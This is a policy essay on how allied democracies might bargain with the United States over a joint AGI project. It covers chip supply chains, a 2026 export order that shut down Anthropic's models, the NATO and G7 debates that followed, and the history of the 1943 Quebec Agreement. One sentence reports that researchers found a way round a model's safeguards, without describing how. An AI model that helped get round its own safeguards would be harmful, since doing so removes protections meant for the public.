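Partners' most obvious contribution is money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight smaller founders in its plan would hold 15% of the project, so their share of the cost of one such run would be $150 billion. That would help, but at the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of more than $600 billion that year. Partners' money would matter more if investors became less willing to fund AI.

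Talent may matter more than money. Foreign researchers might not want to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best Americans might refuse to work for a purely national project or put up with its security rules. Forethought thinks an international project would recruit both groups more easily.

The partners' best asset is their place in the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each controlled item in nuclear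 trade. Partners could promise the United States priority, help chip makers expand, and refuse to sell to rivals.

### Which threats are believable

Partners could also threaten to withhold all of this. Forethought lists possible threats, including refusing to supply chip-making machines, selling them to China instead, cyberattacks and war. It argues that as AGI approaches, governments would fear total disempowerment and might do things that seem absurd today. But the more extreme threats are hard to believe from countries that rely on American troops and nuclear weapons for their defence.

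| What partners could withhold | Who has it | How believable the threat is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-making machines and optics | Netherlands, Germany | Moderately, but existing factories would keep running for a time |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Weakly, because it relies on American troops against North Korea |
| Chip-making chemicals | Japan | Weakly, because it relies on the United States against China |
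| Electricity | Canada | Weakly, because the United States can retaliate through trade |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada and others | Weakly, because people can emigrate |
| Access to customers | European Union | Fairly strongly, because it can use ordinary regulation |

Ontario tried a milder form of withholding in March 2025, when it put a 25% surcharge on electricity sold to three American states in response to President Trump's tariffs. Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after it began.

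Japan's experience with South Korea is slightly more encouraging for a country that controls chip supplies. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. The South Koreans were alarmed, found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home. Allies can evidently restrict supplies to each other, but the threat becomes less effective once the target starts preparing for it.

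In theory, the Dutch have more leverage than anyone else. ASML's chipmaking machines need regular servicing and spare parts, so if the Netherlands stopped ASML from providing them, even factories that already have the machines would gradually suffer. But the machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego, which Washington could withhold in return. A Dutch embargo would also hurt Taiwan's factories first, along with every European company that buys their chips. So far the Netherlands has mostly used its position on Washington's behalf, by refusing to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

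Access to Europe's market might give it better leverage, since a regulator can delay a product without the government openly starting a dispute. The United States can retaliate against this too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chips against countries whose digital rules he disliked.

Partners would do better to bargain together, because Washington could single out the Netherlands for punishment if it acted alone. Forethought wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States, and suggests that their threats may not need to be very credible because they would be asking for little. The United States would indeed give up little on everyday decisions, which it would still control, but a president would probably see the rule that would let four partners stop a deployment as a large concession.

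How much Washington would give up for an agreement also depends on what it expects from AI. Forethought distinguishes between an American elite that sees AI as a technology like electricity and one that expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. In the first case, the main attraction of an agreement is sharing costs. In the second, Forethought thinks an agreement is more likely because both sides would make larger sacrifices to get one. But a government that expected to gain decisive power within a year might be the least willing to share it.

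### Europe's own AI

Partners would have more bargaining power if they could do without American models. Europe has serious military AI companies. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, makes software for weapons, vehicles and planning, and its systems have run in fighter jets and on drones in Ukraine. In 2025 it agreed to develop military AI with the French company Mistral, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral the same year.

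A drone that recognises a tank doesn't need a frontier model, so Europe could be fairly independent in much of its military AI while depending on the United States for the most capable general models. The gap in general models is large. The EU's plan for AI "gigafactories" involved about €20 billion for up to five sites with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each, around a thirtieth of what the four American companies planned to invest in 2026. Most of the chips would be American designs. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) explained that when the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, complained in June about losing access to Anthropic's models, the difficulty was that European laboratories had no equivalent.

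Europeans could also run Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi, whose weights anyone can download. Washington can't switch off a copy already on a European server. But few defence ministries would want to rely on a Chinese model for secret work, and threatening to use one might end the negotiations.

Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker. Airbus began in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A European AI project might catch up much faster and still be too late to affect the American one.

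### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, his letter gave no reason but threatened civil and criminal penalties.

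The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone can check the comparison.

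Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

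Neither provision fits the order well. The department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The second provision concerns particular countries, yet the order applied to Canadians and Dutch people as much as to Russians. A company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

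This uncertainty leaves allies with little protection. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that individual enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule, without the public consultation that regulation requires. Allies can comment on a draft regulation, but they may not learn about a letter to a company until they have lost access.

### Who got back in

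| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: still only US organisations |
| September | Mythos 5.1: only US organisations, with British government testers refused |
| October | The White House drops its objection to British testing |

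Before the order, some allies had better access. Britain was among the few countries that could test the first version of Mythos in the spring, and IBTimes UK counted 150 organisations in 15 countries after Anthropic widened the programme. Australian security agencies got access about two weeks before the ban. Although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, they still lacked Mythos when Fable returned in July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

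OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

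To end the dispute, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt reports of serious misuse. An allied partner would want much the same rights, but only the American government got them, and it did so by showing that it could shut the product down.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies". The security reason is fair, because a model that finds flaws in American networks could help anyone who gets it before they are fixed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold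 new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain, a close ally with one of the world's best testing teams, was able to recover its access in a few weeks by asking. But it had no right to that access, and Washington could withdraw it again when the next model appears.

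### The argument around the Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the June order ended. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Trump arrived with unusual leverage because his government could decide which allies got the most capable models. European institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt.

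The leaders left the dispute out of their declaration. The text in Secunda TV's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara*, which still has one spending figure blank, says the allies are building a shared transatlantic cloud for warfighting and adopting powerful AI models. It doesn't mention who may use those models or who can cut off access to them. Newsbeast's *Οι ηγέτες του ΝΑΤΟ συμφώνησαν για εξοπλιστικά προγράμματα άνω των 50 δισ* likewise describes AI in the final declaration only as something the cloud will use.

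Since then, American companies have given the allies access to better tools, on terms that Washington can change. By the time OpenAI announced its work with NATO in November, it also had partnerships with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

### Opposed to the UN, or to any outside control?

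Some AI developers want a formal arrangement among allies. On 17 June, five days after the order, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind addressed a private lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, which the head of OpenAI also attended. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they called for a U.S.-led coalition without China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that its members cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take the lead on standards.

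The article overstates the idea by comparing it to a NATO for AI, since nothing reported from the lunch would give a member a vote on what an American project does. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a looser forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis. All three companies would also benefit from a coalition that kept foreign markets open to them.

In September the American government rejected global governance outright. The Irish Times reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly the US would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Norwegian and Finnish call for an international institution came out the same week.

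The administration is willing to work with allies. It set up Pax Silica to organise chip supplies among friendly countries, and brought Japan into the Genesis Mission. Trump's remark that a leader doesn't "open it up" was about China, which would have a say in any UN body but not in an allied one.

Kratsios's objection went beyond the UN, though. He spoke of dialogue "in this forum and in others", and according to a summary of the speech on Mondaq, he warned against new international structures that could constrain innovation. An allied board that could stop a training run would be such a structure, even if every member were in NATO. American policy in 2026 therefore leaves room for partners to receive access, supply parts and agree on test standards. No senior official has suggested that partners could refuse consent to something the United States wants to do.

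That could change with another president or a frightening accident. Forethought is working out a plan now mainly because political opinion might shift suddenly. If it did, partners might get a president to sign a remarkable promise, as Churchill once did.

### The promise made at Quebec

Britain was ahead in atomic research at first. In July 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped convince the Americans. When Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, the British government responded coolly. Within a year the American programme was overtaking the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should seek a merger while it still had something to contribute. By then the Americans were less interested, and in January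 1943 they stopped sharing most of their information.

Churchill appealed to Roosevelt directly. On 19 August 1943 the two men signed a secret agreement in Quebec with five main terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
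- The American president would decide what share Britain received of any industrial and commercial benefits after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the joint work.

The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. It reviewed the programme, divided scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. Scientists in the same line of research could exchange information fully, but sharing information about the big production plants required special arrangements. British scientists soon joined the American laboratories.

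The United States asked for Britain's consent to use the bomb against Japan. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed. Britain did not try to influence the choice of targets. The consent clause worked this one time, but Britain had no wish to refuse.

Roosevelt had gone further in September 1944, when he and Churchill agreed in another secret paper that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy, which someone had apparently filed with naval papers, and had to ask the British for one. In November 1945 President Truman signed a short statement in favour of "full and effective" atomic cooperation with Britain and Canada. The following April he told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee,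 that the statement didn't oblige the United States to help Britain build plants.

Congress then ended most of the cooperation by passing the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement.

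Leading members of Congress learned of the consent clause in May 1947 and were appalled. Senator Arthur Vandenberg found it unthinkable that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon. Britain badly needed American economic aid, which Vandenberg's committee would have to approve. In January 1948 the Combined Policy Committee recorded a new arrangement, the "modus vivendi", in which Britain gave up its right of consent. The United States got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, including the half that would otherwise have gone to Britain. Britain got technical information in nine limited areas.

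Attlee tried to recover some say over the bomb's use in December 1950, after Truman had alarmed the allies by talking about the bomb during the Korean War. Truman told him privately that he would not use it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked for this in writing, Truman replied that if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't improve it. Truman's advisers then made sure the public statement expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed.

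Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which made the US government keener to pool scientific work. Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. The agreement, which is still in force, covers weapon designs, materials and submarine reactors, but gives neither country a veto over the other's weapons.

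### Why the first promise was weak

Secrecy did much to undermine the Quebec Agreement. Congress didn't know about the agreement, so members could contradict it without realizing, and nobody had to argue openly for breaking it. A secret promise also has few defenders once the people who made it are gone, and within two years of signing it Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office.

Congress had not approved the agreement. It rested on Roosevelt's authority, so his successor could read it narrowly and Congress could override it. The 1958 agreement was authorized by law, and Congress had the chance to block it. This is probably one reason it has lasted, though it also helped that Britain by then had its own bombs and useful information to exchange.

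Britain also had no control over the weapon, because the plants, the bombs and the aircraft were American. British scientists could go home, but by 1946 the United States no longer needed them. Britain's only leverage was uranium, which it exchanged in 1948 for the little information it received. Custody of the kind Britain later had with the Thor missiles would have been a much firmer guarantee than Roosevelt's signature, though the Americans would hardly have agreed to it in 1943.

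### What kind of agreement

An AI agreement could take several legal forms in the United States.

| Form | What it needs | How Washington could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive agreement on the president's authority | The president's signature | A president decides to, or Congress passes a contrary law |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | The same, unless the approving law limits the president |
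| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | The same, unless a law or the Senate's terms limit the president |

The last column varies less than one might expect. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. When an act of Congress conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts follow the act. Partner countries would still have a claim under international law, but they couldn't use it to get a data centre switched off.

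Congress can make withdrawal harder. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law. A similar clause for an AI project would at least force a public debate, which Britain never got in 1946. It would also help if Congress had to approve the project's budget every year and could refuse to pay for work that broke the agreement.

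Treaties usually let members leave lawfully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, the leading country could easily describe a breakthrough in AI as an extraordinary event and withdraw.

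Six months could also be a very long time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient in a year, which at a steady rate is about 300 times in six months. If the lead country could keep training during the notice period, it might leave with a far more powerful model than the one its partners had helped to build. Partners could ask for a ban on large training runs from the day anyone gives notice, and for the jointly built weights to stay locked until the partners agree on what to do with them.

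### After a breakthrough

Before AGI exists, nobody knows the value of what the United States would be promising to share. Keeping that promise may require the greatest sacrifice at the time when the United States least needs its partners.

Partners could reduce the risk by contributing in stages. Suppose a partner contributes 100, on some common scale, and receives 150 if the United States keeps its promise but only 40 if it doesn't. If the partner contributes everything at the start, it gains 50 or loses 60, so joining makes sense only if it thinks the promise has at least a 55% chance of being kept. If it can hold back half until the United States has honoured the agreement after a breakthrough, it loses only 10 if the promise is broken, so joining makes sense if the chance is at least 17%.

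Chip supplies and machine servicing are better suited than cash to holding the leading country to its word, because the project needs them continually. But they offer protection only as long as the project needs them. Belfield's case for controlling AI through chips assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and he accepts that big advances in algorithms would weaken it. AI that could design new chip-making machines would weaken it further, although somebody would still have to build and test the machines.

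Some people in the United States may also want the promise to hold. A party that expects to lose the next election has reason to fear what its opponents would do with a centralised AGI project, and an agreement with foreign governments is one way to constrain them. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found a similar motive in postwar Europe, where governments accepted a binding human rights court partly to protect their democracies from future governments. His finding is not very encouraging for partners of the United States, because the strongest supporters were new and fragile democracies, while established ones such as Britain resisted.
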